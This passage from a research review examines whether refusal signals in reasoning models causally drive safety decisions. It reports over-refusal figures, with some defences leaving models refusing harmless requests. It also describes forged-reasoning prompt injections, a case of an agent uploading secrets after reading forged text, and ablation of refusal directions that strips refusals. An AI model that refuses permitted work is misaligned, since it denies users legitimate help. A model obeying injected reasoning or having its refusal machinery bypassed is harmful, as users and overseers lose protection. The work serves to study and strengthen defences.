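A user score of 0.1 gives a 33% chance of success, and a score of 0.4 gives 75%. The probe therefore detects more than the declared role. But the framings also differ in format, which could affect the score and the model's behaviour separately.

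Other researchers have partly reproduced the prediction. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the probe to measure how much a hidden command resembled system text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the probe separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it separated failed attacks from them. In *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B had higher user scores than blocked ones at all 12 layers examined, but the user score did not predict success in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even in GPT-OSS-20B, 96% of the injected passages looked more like tool text than the legitimate data beside them. The score can evidently predict success without showing that the model mistook the command for the user's.

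Prediction alone can't establish the third premise. Ye and colleagues change the text, then measure the activations and the answer, but they never edit the representation of a role directly. Their experiments show that style affects the activations and the answer, but not that it affects the answer through the role representation.

Two later studies did edit activations, with mixed results. Russinovich steered along the axis between the user and tool roles, which changed how often attacks succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B but not on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Yu and colleagues computed a direction from commands the model should carry out and commands it should treat as data. Swapping only the component along this direction, at layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5-7B, changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of simple tests. But in realistic attacks on an agent, removing the excess along this direction left the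 attack success rate near its baseline of 34.6%. Using a direction computed from successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%.

Both studies edited the boundary between instructions and data. The corresponding experiment for forged reasoning would keep the forged text unchanged and lower its reasoning score inside the model. If role confusion causes the compliance, the model should refuse again.

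### Bypassing a check and weakening it

Dilution and role confusion both end in compliance, but they predict different things along the way:

| | Dilution | Role confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | fades as harmless text accumulates | can stay intact |
| Same text in another style | little change | refusals return |
| Restoring the refusal signal to its usual level | refusals return | may change nothing |
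| Lowering the reasoning score of the outside text | little change | refusals return |

The rewording control is evidence that this attack works through role confusion. The reworded forgeries were also a paragraph long, so added text alone can't explain why the originals succeeded six times as often.

There is much less evidence about harm recognition, which Ye and colleagues did not measure. In one published agent transcript, the model writes that it is not allowed to upload secrets, then uploads them after reading the forged reasoning. The forged reasoning seems to have changed the model's decision while leaving its recognition of harm intact, but this is a single case, and the model may have been repeating a rule without recognizing any harm.

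As with a model's own excuses, the prediction also depends on the content of the forged reasoning. Harm recognition may fall if the forgery describes the request as innocent, but not if it only includes a made-up rule that allows the request. A drop in the harm signal alone would therefore not show dilution. Researchers would need to compare the two kinds of forgery at the same length.

Boosting the refusal signal counters dilution by restoring what the harmless text weakened. Under role confusion, however, the signal may have been strong while the model read the request and then lost its influence when the model adopted the forged conclusion. In that case, boosting the signal at the request would do nothing. A large boost just before the answer might still produce a refusal, but that would not show that a weak signal was the original problem.

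The two mechanisms may also work together. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning score of forged text starts low and rises as the text continues. Ye and colleagues suggest that this rise could help explain attacks that use long contexts, but they did not test the idea. Attention may be involved in both mechanisms. Gupta and Tembey identified successful attacks better by measuring the loss of attention to the user's instructions than by using the role probe (AUROC 0.95 vs. 0.82 in the Qwen model and 0.89 vs. 0.80 in the Gemma model).

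Ye and colleagues report in their essay that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently because they have learned to distrust text that looks like their own reasoning. If a model can't tell forged reasoning from its own, it will also distrust its real trace. The model would then be harder to fool, but if it correctly decided in its trace to refuse, that decision would have less control over the answer.

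## What would show that a safety check is causal

Adversarial context changes both a model's activations and its answers, but the first change may not cause the second. A safety signal in the activations can weaken whenever the model complies and still have no influence on the decision. Critics who call safety training "superficial" sometimes mean that the signal lacks this influence, though they also use the word for other faults.

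### Three meanings of "superficial"

The oldest complaint about safety training is that it reaches only the first few tokens of an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues trace this to a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which found that training mainly changes the probabilities of those tokens. A chat model that has learned to begin with "I'm sorry" may not refuse if its answer begins some other way. Reasoning models write hundreds of tokens before they answer, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, although the distilled models' dependence on the opening sentence of the trace looks similar. A check this shallow can still be causal, since it may respond to harm and produce the refusal, but it is easy to bypass because it acts over so little text.

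"Superficial" can also mean that a model, or a researcher's probe, responds to a cue that tends to accompany harm. In *Latent Safety Probes*, an audit from Fujitsu Research, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found several such cues in their own data. Some prompts carried item numbers that correlated with the correct labels. In a test with conversational personas, response length alone predicted the outcome for Llama-3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. A loading error once filled the examples with placeholder text, so a probe could have scored perfectly just by detecting the placeholders.

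Finally, the safety reasoning in a trace may have no effect on the answer, as in the hypothetical model that decides first and writes its reasons afterwards. That model does make a substantive check for harm, but it does so before it writes the trace. Conversely, a model's answer could depend completely on its trace even though the model only looks for keywords and doesn't check for harm.

### A ladder of evidence

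These faults call for different tests, and most studies run only one or two. Arranged from weakest to strongest, the evidence for a causal check forms a ladder:

| Rung | Question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Does the signal separate harmful requests from harmless ones? | The model may not use it |
| Predictive | Among requests on the same topic, does it predict which ones the model refuses? | The decision may happen elsewhere |
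| Removal | Do refusals stop when researchers remove it? | The removal may have damaged something else |
| Restoration | If it has weakened, do refusals return when researchers put it back? | It may push the model to refuse anything |
| Specificity | Do harmless answers and other abilities stay the same? | Attacks may work in some other way |
| Mediation | Does the attack succeed by weakening it? | It may account for only part of the effect |
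| Completeness | Does any other route also produce refusals? | |

A probe that separates requests about forgery from requests for recipes may have learned only the topic. It would provide stronger evidence if it could predict which of several requests about forgery the model will refuse.

For removal, Barez and colleagues propose a necessity score. Applied to refusal, it is

necessity = 1 − (refusal rate without the signal) / (normal refusal rate).

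If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests normally and 9% without the signal, the score is 0.9. They recommend comparing this with the effect of removing random components of the same size. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give in to users, adds a useful control by also ablating a direction that had already failed its validation tests. If that had changed the model's behaviour, it would have meant that ablation was disturbing the model in some general way.

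Restoration raises a weakened signal only to its usual level, while addition may raise it well beyond that. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency by a stricter test than either, which keeps the activations of the components under study and replaces everything else with reference values. This would be very hard to do in a model that also has to write a coherent reasoning trace.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives good evidence of specificity. Before any ablation, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused every prompt in two sets, one of harmful requests and one of self-referential prompts. The researchers split the refusal direction into components and found 250 small features of the activations that matched each one. Ablating the first group of features cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left self-referential refusals at 100%. Ablating the second group cut self-referential refusals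 to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features had no effect. A general loss of function could not explain why each group mostly affected a different kind of refusal.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablating a component that matters can leave a model's behavior unchanged, because other components may compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) demonstrates this in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. When the researchers removed the attention heads that normally supply the name, backup heads compensated and the model still largely preferred the correct name. The more of the main heads they removed, the more the backup heads contributed. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not compensate, revealed a drop in performance that the first ablation had hidden.

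Something similar may happen with refusal. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports a control in which removing up to 20 attention heads that seemed critical for safety reversed at most one refusal out of 39 to 50 in each of three chat models. Removing 20 random heads reversed none. Either the chosen heads were not needed for refusal or other heads replaced them, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

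An inaccurate direction can also produce a false negative. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* transferred refusal directions from ordinary chat models into models with a different architecture. With a crude mapping, their cosine similarity to the receiving model's own refusal direction was only 0.68 (from Llama) and 0.35 (from Mistral), and ablating them barely changed compliance. A better mapping raised the similarity to 0.998 in Falcon-Mamba, and ablation then worked.

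The opposite mistake is to count incoherent text as compliance. For one combination of models in the same paper, ablation produced mostly incoherent text, which the automated judge scored as harmful answers. The researchers noticed this and left the result out of their causal evidence.

A model can also stop refusing without starting to help. *Centered Ablation* (2026) ablated a direction in Gemma-2-9B and removed the usual opening of a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then deflected the request, and the attack success rate stayed near 14%. The paper also found a second direction that separated deflecting from complying, but ablating it alone did nothing, and switching between the two directions worked no better than ablating the first. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), ablating 0.1% of the feed-forward activations cut refusal rates by 32 to 85 percentage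 points in eight Llama and Qwen chat models. Yet scores on StrongREJECT, which grades how much help the answer gives, rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models.

### Ablating a direction in reasoning models

These problems matter for the two main ablation studies of reasoning models, which seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues removed most of Qwen3-14B's refusals by ablating one direction, which raised attack success from 11% to 91%, and they induced refusals by adding the same direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that ablation works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models.

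They tested two directions in each of their four models. One came from the template tokens between the request and the trace, and the other from all the tokens of the trace. The middle columns below give the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused. The last two give average compliance scores, from 0 to 1, on 24 requests that all four models had always refused:

| Model | Refused, normal | Refused, template direction ablated | Refused, trace direction ablated | Score, template direction ablated | Score, trace direction ablated |
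|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On the 487 requests, the effect in these four models is about as strong as in Qwen3-14B. Their necessity scores range from 0.74 to 0.99, and Qwen3-14B's is 1 − 9/89 = 0.90. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the 24 hardest requests and how Yamaguchi and colleagues scored them.

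The refusal rate and the score on the hard requests are biased in opposite directions. The refusal rate exaggerates the effect because it seems to count a request as refused only if its average score over up to 25 answers is below 0.4. A model that refused half the time and complied fully otherwise would average 0.5 and count as not refusing. The score on the hard requests understates the effect because an unfinished trace counts as 0. Ablating the template direction left 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or gibberish. The average over all attempts was 0.56, so the finished ones averaged about 0.56 / 0.60 = 0.93. In this model, ablation usually produced either near-complete compliance or a breakdown.

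In R1 8B, ablating the template direction gave an average score of only 0.29 on the hard requests. The scoring of unfinished attempts can't explain this low average, because only 1.2% of attempts were unfinished. Ablating the trace direction instead raised the average to 0.89. The template direction captures only part of whatever sustains refusal in this model after the request ends.

The studies also removed different things. The direction in Qwen3-14B mixes harm with refusal, so ablating it may also have removed some of the model's ability to recognize harm. Yamaguchi and colleagues came closer to isolating refusal because all their requests were harmful or borderline, though the refused requests were probably more harmful than the others.

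Published examples suggest that ablation may disrupt different parts of the safety check in different models. The ablated R1 models condemned the request in their answers and then fulfilled it, as if they still recognised the harm. The ablated GPT-OSS-20B's traces instead raised the possibility that the request was for a story or for legitimate research. One or two examples per model can't establish this difference, but counting how often each pattern appears across the whole test set would be easy.

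The studies differ most clearly in the side effects of ablation. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the trace direction, scores on hard mathematics, science and reasoning tests usually showed a relative drop of 5% to 30%, so a model that had solved half the problems would then solve between 35% and 47.5% of them. In chat models, Arditi and colleagues saw scores on most tests change by less than two points. The trace direction is an average over every token of the trace, so it may include general features of how the model reasons. Zhao and colleagues report no such tests for Qwen3-14B, so their ablation may be equally damaging, and their result may look cleaner partly because of what they measured.

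Zhao and colleagues also chose the layer and token at which ablation reduced refusal most. This is a reasonable way to find a strong intervention, but the model may not rely most on the direction it selects. In the four models of the other study, the two directions generally had low cosine similarity, yet ablating either one removed most refusals. This suggests that several directions contribute to refusal, which makes the top rung of the ladder harder to reach.

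### The Fujitsu audit

Li and colleagues turned a similar list of requirements into eleven tests. They applied them to probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Eight tests concern prediction, two concern causation, and one measures how easily someone with access to the activations can fool the probe:

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples represent the intended concept | partial |
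| Layer | The best layer lies in the middle or later part of the model | pass |
| Shortcuts | Paraphrasing costs less than 15 points of AUROC | pass |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on new kinds of harm | pass |
| Length | Similar results on texts of equal length | partial |
| Natural text | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations | partial |
| Input only | At least 10 points better than a probe on the raw input | pass |
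| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to about 0.5 | pass |
| Perturbation | No threshold | reported only |
| Agreement of methods | Three interventions rank prompts alike | fail in all four models |
| Specificity | Ablation preserves other abilities | pass in Llama, fail in Qwen3-8B |

A probe can pass a robustness test and still rely on a shortcut that the test doesn't remove. The probes lost only 0.7 points under paraphrasing, but the paraphrases kept the telltale item numbers, so the test could not show whether the probes relied on them.

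To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues trained new probes on data with the numbering fixed and no request appearing in both training and testing. They kept harm and behaviour separate because a model can refuse a harmful request. For example, Llama refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests scored it 0.998, while the probe for unsafe responses scored the refusal 0.069. Both were right, but a monitor that used the first score to predict misbehaviour would have raised a false alarm.

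The probe for unsafe responses reads only the last token of the prompt, before Llama generates anything. Its AUROC was 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 among harmful ones. The second figure is strong evidence that the probe predicts whether the response will be unsafe, because a probe that detected only harmful requests could not tell which of them would get unsafe responses. Over all requests, AUROC was lower in Gemma (0.938), Mistral (0.899) and Qwen3-8B (0.889).

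How useful a probe seems also depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the older data, the probes beat a list of 16 refusal phrases by about 0.39 in AUROC, but the list did worse than guessing. The probes had no advantage in predicting behaviour over a group of safety classifiers that could read the responses (0.83 against 0.84).

The causal tests went worse. Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how strongly each prompt's outcome depended on the signal. Steering added a direction that a classifier had found to the model's activations. Attribution patching used gradients to estimate what would happen if activations from another prompt replaced the originals. The third method learned a single direction and swapped only the component along it between prompts. They then compared how the methods ranked the prompts, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair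 of methods. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Steering and the learned exchange correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, but attribution patching correlated with either of them at only −0.20 to 0.05. The signal may still have a causal effect. Attribution patching is an approximation and may be wrong here, while the other two may agree partly because both act along a single direction. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.6 themselves. Still, a claim about which refusals depend on the signal can change with the method, so one intervention is not enough to support it.

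The failure on specificity is less informative because something was probably wrong with the test setup. Ablation reduced Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics from 25% to 22%, a relative loss of 12% where the limit was 2%. But the unaltered model scored 10.6% on a four-option knowledge test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama lost little or nothing on any ability test, though it refused slightly more harmless requests (8.8%, up from 6.0%). The researchers didn't run this test on Mistral or Gemma.

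### Whether a signal carries the attack's effect

A signal that passed both causal tests still might not explain why an attack succeeds. Ablation removes the signal entirely, while an attack may weaken it by only a fifth. If the model would still refuse with the signal at four fifths of its normal strength, the attack must work in some other way.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular component. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied it to six small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, some with chat training and some without. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in a few keywords. Then they ran the harmful prompt again with one component's activations taken from the harmless run. The indirect effect is the amount by which this moved the prediction of the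 next token towards the harmless run:

indirect effect = distance before the swap − distance after it.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The model gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 after the harmful prompt, and the reverse after the harmless one, so the distance is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the swap changes the probabilities after the harmful prompt to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance falls to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The indirect effect is the decrease in distance, 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6.

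Late feed-forward parts had the largest positive effects, about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while most attention parts had almost none. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content comes mainly from failures in the late feed-forward parts. But a chat model that refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one would show the same pattern if those parts carried the refusal. Moving the model's prediction towards the harmless run would then mean moving it away from "Sorry". Their results can't distinguish between these explanations because they measured only the next token and did not count refusals.

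Their results for whole layers are also puzzling. If the swap had replaced everything a layer passes on, all later computation would have matched the harmless run, and the effect would have been maximal in every layer. But they report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last, so the swap must have been incomplete.

For attacks, the comparison should be between the same harmful request with and without adversarial context. One of the measures that Barez and colleagues describe then becomes

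share recovered = (restored − attacked) / (plain − attacked),

where each term is a refusal rate. If a model refuses 90% of plain requests, 40% under attack and 70% under attack with the signal restored, the share is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.6. The measure needs an attack with a large effect. If the attack lowered refusals only from 90% to 88% and restoration raised them to 94%, the share would be a meaningless 3.

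The *LongGuard* experiments that restored attention came close to a mediation test, but they measured whether the model detected harm, not whether it refused. Restoring the harm signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B did test refusal, but it also made the model refuse many harmless prompts.

### When the trace does the work

A trace is easier to edit than an activation, so researchers can test its causal role directly. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this on problems unrelated to safety. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its trace, cut off everything after that step and let the model continue. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the harder the test, the more often the error led to a wrong answer:

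| Test | Normal accuracy | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These tests used different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also inserted numerical errors into a harder arithmetic task. The model followed 64.5% of them, which makes difficulty the more likely explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same trend, but it was weaker in R1 7B, which followed fewer errors overall. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but Yamaguchi and colleagues note that R1 7B only imitated its teacher's traces, so it may have copied the habit of checking its work.

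If refusal works the same way, the trace would matter little for a clearly harmful request, such as one to forge a passport, and much more for a borderline one, as resampled traces already suggest. However, a low rate on this test doesn't prove that the model ignores the rest of the trace, because a model that ignores one wrong step may still rely on the correct steps before it.

Jia and Mu also found that a signal can pass the weaker tests and fail a stronger one. Probes in Gemma predicted fairly well whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an error. But steering along one probe direction at a time, in 11,556 runs, did not change which of these it did. Steering along eight directions together changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error and left most of the rest unchanged.

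### The main studies on the ladder

In this table, "partly" means a study tested the rung indirectly or with mixed results, and a dash means the study did not test it.

| Study and models | Readable | Predictive | Removal | Restoration | Specificity | Mediation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, 13 chat models | yes | – | yes | partly | yes | partly | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | yes | – | yes | partly | – | partly | – |
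| Yamaguchi and colleagues, four reasoning models | – | – | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Ri and colleagues, four reasoning models | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, four instruction-tuned models | yes | yes | partly | – | partly | – | – |
| Yin and colleagues, R1 7B and others | yes | – | – | partly | – | – | – |
| Yong and Bach, s1.1-7B | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| *First Token Matters*, three R1 models | yes | – | yes | yes | partly | – | – |
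| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Qwen2.5-1.5B | yes | – | – | yes | no | partly | – |
| Chen and colleagues, six guard models | yes | – | – | partly | partly | partly | – |
| Ganguli and Moraffah, six small models | – | – | – | – | – | partly | – |

The studies in these rows use different models and signals, so their results can't simply be combined. For example, a result from removing a signal in Qwen3-14B is weak evidence about whether the signal that predicts refusal in Llama also causes it.

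### One experiment for the whole ladder

A single experiment could test every rung on one signal in one model, using the harmfulness direction because it is the signal closest to the check itself. Qwen3-14B would be a good choice because ablation has a strong effect there, and GPT-OSS-20B would be a useful second case because of its explicit safety training.

The researchers would write 400 pairs of requests that share an alarming word but differ in harm, such as killing a neighbour's dog and killing a frozen process. They would use half the pairs to find the direction and the other half for testing. They would give the model each test request on its own, after a long harmless context known to lower its refusal rate, and after an equally long context that doesn't. The signal counts as readable only if it separates the two requests in each pair. It counts as predictive only if its strength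 after the refusal-lowering context predicts which harmful requests the model still refuses, and does so better than a classifier that sees only the request's words and length.

To test removal, researchers would lower the signal for each harmful request to the level of its harmless partner. That level occurs in ordinary use, so this should do less damage than setting the signal to zero. To test restoration, they would take a request that follows the harmful context and raise the signal to its level for the same request alone. They would also lower the signal for the request alone to its level after the context. In each case, they would change the signal only at the request and template tokens, then let the model write a new trace.

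The results would separate explanations that a plain ablation confuses. With invented refusal rates for harmful requests, the patterns would look like this:

| Run | The signal is the only route | The signal has no effect | There is a second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Request alone, signal lowered | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| After the context | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| After the context, signal restored | 90% | 40% | 90% |

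Lowering the signal changes nothing in either of the last two columns, so only restoring it can distinguish a useless signal from one backed up by a second route. If the results suggested a second route, the researchers would lower the signal again while also replacing the trace with neutral text or holding the most responsive attention heads at their normal outputs. If refusals then stopped, they would have found the second route.

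Three controls would test whether the effect is specific. First, the researchers would apply the same restoration to the harmless partners, each to its own normal level, and the model should still answer them. Second, moving the activations equally far along random directions should not bring refusals back. Third, mathematics scores should not fall. The researchers would also repeat the earlier "Certainly" or "No" test to check that the signal represents harm rather than just a push towards refusal.

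Graders would sort the answers into refusals, deflections, broken text and real help, without knowing which run produced them. With 200 harmful test requests, the margin of error on a refusal rate is at most about seven percentage points, small enough to separate the patterns in the table. Ten answers to each of the 400 test requests in each of the seven kinds of run would make 28,000 answers per model, less than half as many as Yamaguchi and colleagues generated per model.

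## Whether safety training strengthens the check or only adds refusals

Any attempt to repair a model's safety also tests its safety reasoning pathway. If a model complies with harmful requests because a link in that pathway is weak, strengthening the link should restore refusals of those requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. If the model refuses both kinds more often, the repair may only have made it more reluctant to answer.

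### Nine defences on four models

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Three add text to the trace while the model runs, such as a safety sentence at the start or reminders at points where the model seems undecided. The other six train the model. STAR-1, for example, trains it on 1,000 examples whose traces reason from written policies. ThinkSafe steers the model towards refusal so that it writes its own safety traces, then fine-tunes it on them.

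The table shows some of the results. The last column is the percentage of harmful requests the model refused minus the percentage of harmless requests it refused. A model that refused at random would score 0.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.9 |
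| Phi-4-Reasoning | none | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | safety sentence | 31.9% | 71.9% | −3.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | RAPO | 44.0% | 67.5% | −11.5 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly lower one of the two error rates while raising the other. Some did worse. STAIR, which trains a model to prefer better safety reasoning, left Qwen3-8B refusing harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk, left GPT-OSS-20B refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

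However, a defence can improve a model's judgement and still fail to lower both rates if it also makes the model more cautious. A wider gap can be a sign of better judgement, but it can also come from added caution alone, because a model that refuses almost nothing has a small gap however well it judges. Suppose a model scores each request and refuses those above a threshold, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal curves of equal width. Moving the threshold alone could then widen Qwen3-8B's gap from 7.1 points to at most 17. With ThinkSafe the gap reached 24.5 points, so the model probably did get somewhat better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, though it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones.

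The same calculation for Olmo-3-7B-Think gives a limit of about 10 points, and the three defences that add text raised its gap from 8.2 to between 18.5 and 22.6. The defences therefore did more than add refusals in this model. "Only adds refusals" is a much better description of the results for Phi-4-Reasoning, where all three defences pushed the gap below zero.

GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four models with documented deliberative alignment, and fine-tuning on STAR-1 made it comply with almost three times as many harmful requests. The STAR-1 traces were not generated by the model itself, so imitating them may have overwritten some of what OpenAI had trained into it.

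### Changes of stance after a defence

Ri and colleagues also counted how often the model changed its stance in the trace in a way that significantly affected the answer. The defences that add text usually made these shifts rarer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, they fell from 0.14 per trace to between 0.01 and 0.05. GPT-OSS-20B was a partial exception, since reminders raised its count from 0.09 to 0.13.

The effect of training depended on where the traces came from. ThinkSafe and STAIR use the model's own traces. After this training, a probe at the first token predicted refusal about as well as before, but changes of stance became rarer, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and a similar method, SafeKey, use traces from elsewhere. They lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 and reduced the total number of changes, but mostly preserved those that affected the answer.

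Fewer changes of stance do not necessarily mean a weaker check. A model that recognises the harm in its first sentence and sticks with refusing never changes stance, even if its refusal depends entirely on that sentence. A defence that makes a model refuse 70% of harmless requests also leaves fewer cases in which the model is undecided. These counts show that the defences did not make models deliberate more visibly, but they can't show whether recognising harm now has more or less control over the answer.

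### Deciding before the trace begins

Most of the nine defences try to improve the safety reasoning in the trace. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, from March 2026, instead trains the model to make the safety decision before the trace starts. Its method, PreSafe, begins with a safer model, such as the same reasoning model with thinking switched off. The researchers record which requests that model refuses and train a small classifier to predict its refusals. The classifier gives every training request a refusal probability, *q*.

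During training, a temporary layer reads the reasoning model's activations over the request and produces its own probability, *p*. The penalty for a mismatch is

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

If the classifier scores the forged passport at *q* = 0.95 and the layer scores it at *p* = 0.2, the penalty is 1.54. If the layer scores it at *p* = 0.9, the penalty is only 0.22. Training changes the weights of both the model and the layer to reduce this penalty. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests straight away and to reason normally about harmless ones. After training, the researchers discard the layer.

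PreSafe lowered attack success on StrongREJECT from 26–67% to 3–7% in six reasoning models. On WildJailbreak, which is harder, attack success fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. The training data included about 5,000 harmful requests in a range of adversarial styles, so WildJailbreak may not be very different from what the models had seen.

A comparison in R1 7B shows what the extra layer contributed:

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
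|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| PreSafe without the layer | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals fixed most failures on plain harmful requests but did little against attacks. Most of the improvement against attacks came from training the model's activations to encode the decision whether to refuse. This is good evidence that training an internal signal can do more than training a model to imitate refusals. However, the comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, so the model may also have become more reluctant in general.

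The researchers' only analysis of the models' internals was to check which weights had changed. The largest changes were in the feed-forward parts of the deeper layers, but this doesn't show that the trained signal controls refusal. The model could have learned to carry a signal that the temporary layer can read, while refusing for some other reason. The temporary layer's weights define a direction in activation space, so the researchers could have tested this by ablating that direction in the finished model and counting refusals.

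### A learned token at the start of the trace

SafeToken, from *First Token Matters*, changes far less. It freezes the whole model and trains one artificial token, a vector of 4,096 numbers in R1 8B, that goes at the end of every prompt, just before the reasoning. The token starts as a copy of the model's vector for the word "Safety", and training on 1,000 examples adjusts it to make safe responses more likely. It is meant to prevent the onset refusal collapse that the paper measured at the first generated token.

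| Model | StrongREJECT | Adversarial suffixes | WildJailbreak | Errors on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 37.3% → 2.2% | 62.0% → 25.3% | 50.8% → 23.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% |
| R1 7B | 49.2% → 4.8% | 64.5% → 16.0% | 52.7% → 24.9% | 13.2% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 0.0% | 43.5% → 8.3% | 39.8% → 16.4% | 1.6% → 11.2% |

XSTest is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with some harmful ones for contrast. The error rates rose in all three models, and nearly tripled in R1 7B. But in R1 8B, the learned token did better on both StrongREJECT and XSTest than the eight-token safety sentence described earlier. A better intervention at the same place can evidently improve the trade-off.

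The token protects less well against attacks than against plain requests. *First Token Matters* attributes this to the step that each attack disrupts. If the model has recognised the harm, the token can help it refuse, but if the attack has hidden the harm, the token can't help. This is plausible, though the researchers didn't measure harm recognition under these attacks.

They tested whether the token's position matters. When they trained a token for the front of the prompt, attack success on StrongREJECT was 41.9% for R1 8B and 64.9% for R1 7B, higher than with no token. This seems to support the idea that refusal fails at the start of the trace, but it may only show that a safety signal has to come after the request. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so a token at the front can't use any information from the request, while one at the end can use all of it.

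In R1 8B, the refusal signal no longer collapsed once the token was in place. A token that made the model refuse everything would have the same effect on harmful requests. Ruling this out would require measuring the signal on harmless requests with the token present, and that measurement is missing.

### How few examples are enough

Two other repairs use ordinary fine-tuning but very little data. Cliff-as-a-Judge, from Yin and colleagues, picks training examples by the size of the refusal cliff:

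misalignment = highest refusal score in the trace − refusal score just before the answer.

A request that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7, and one that falls from 0.3 to 0.1 scores 0.2. On this view, training on the first should be more useful because the model already has the signal and only has to keep it.

Fine-tuning on the 700 highest-scoring examples from about 40,000 in WildJailbreak's training set lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in R1 8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% in R1 7B. The full training set lowered it slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but reduced general ability a little more. R1 7B's score on one knowledge test fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with 700 examples and to 42.9% with all of them.

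The comparison did not include a set of 700 randomly chosen examples, so it's unclear how much the selection contributed. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach added 50 random examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train s1.1-7B, then repeated the training from the same chat model. Attack success on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the 50 examples, and mathematics and science scores stayed about as high. The two experiments used different models and data mixes, but if 50 random examples can lower attack success this much, 700 random ones might have worked as well as the selected ones.

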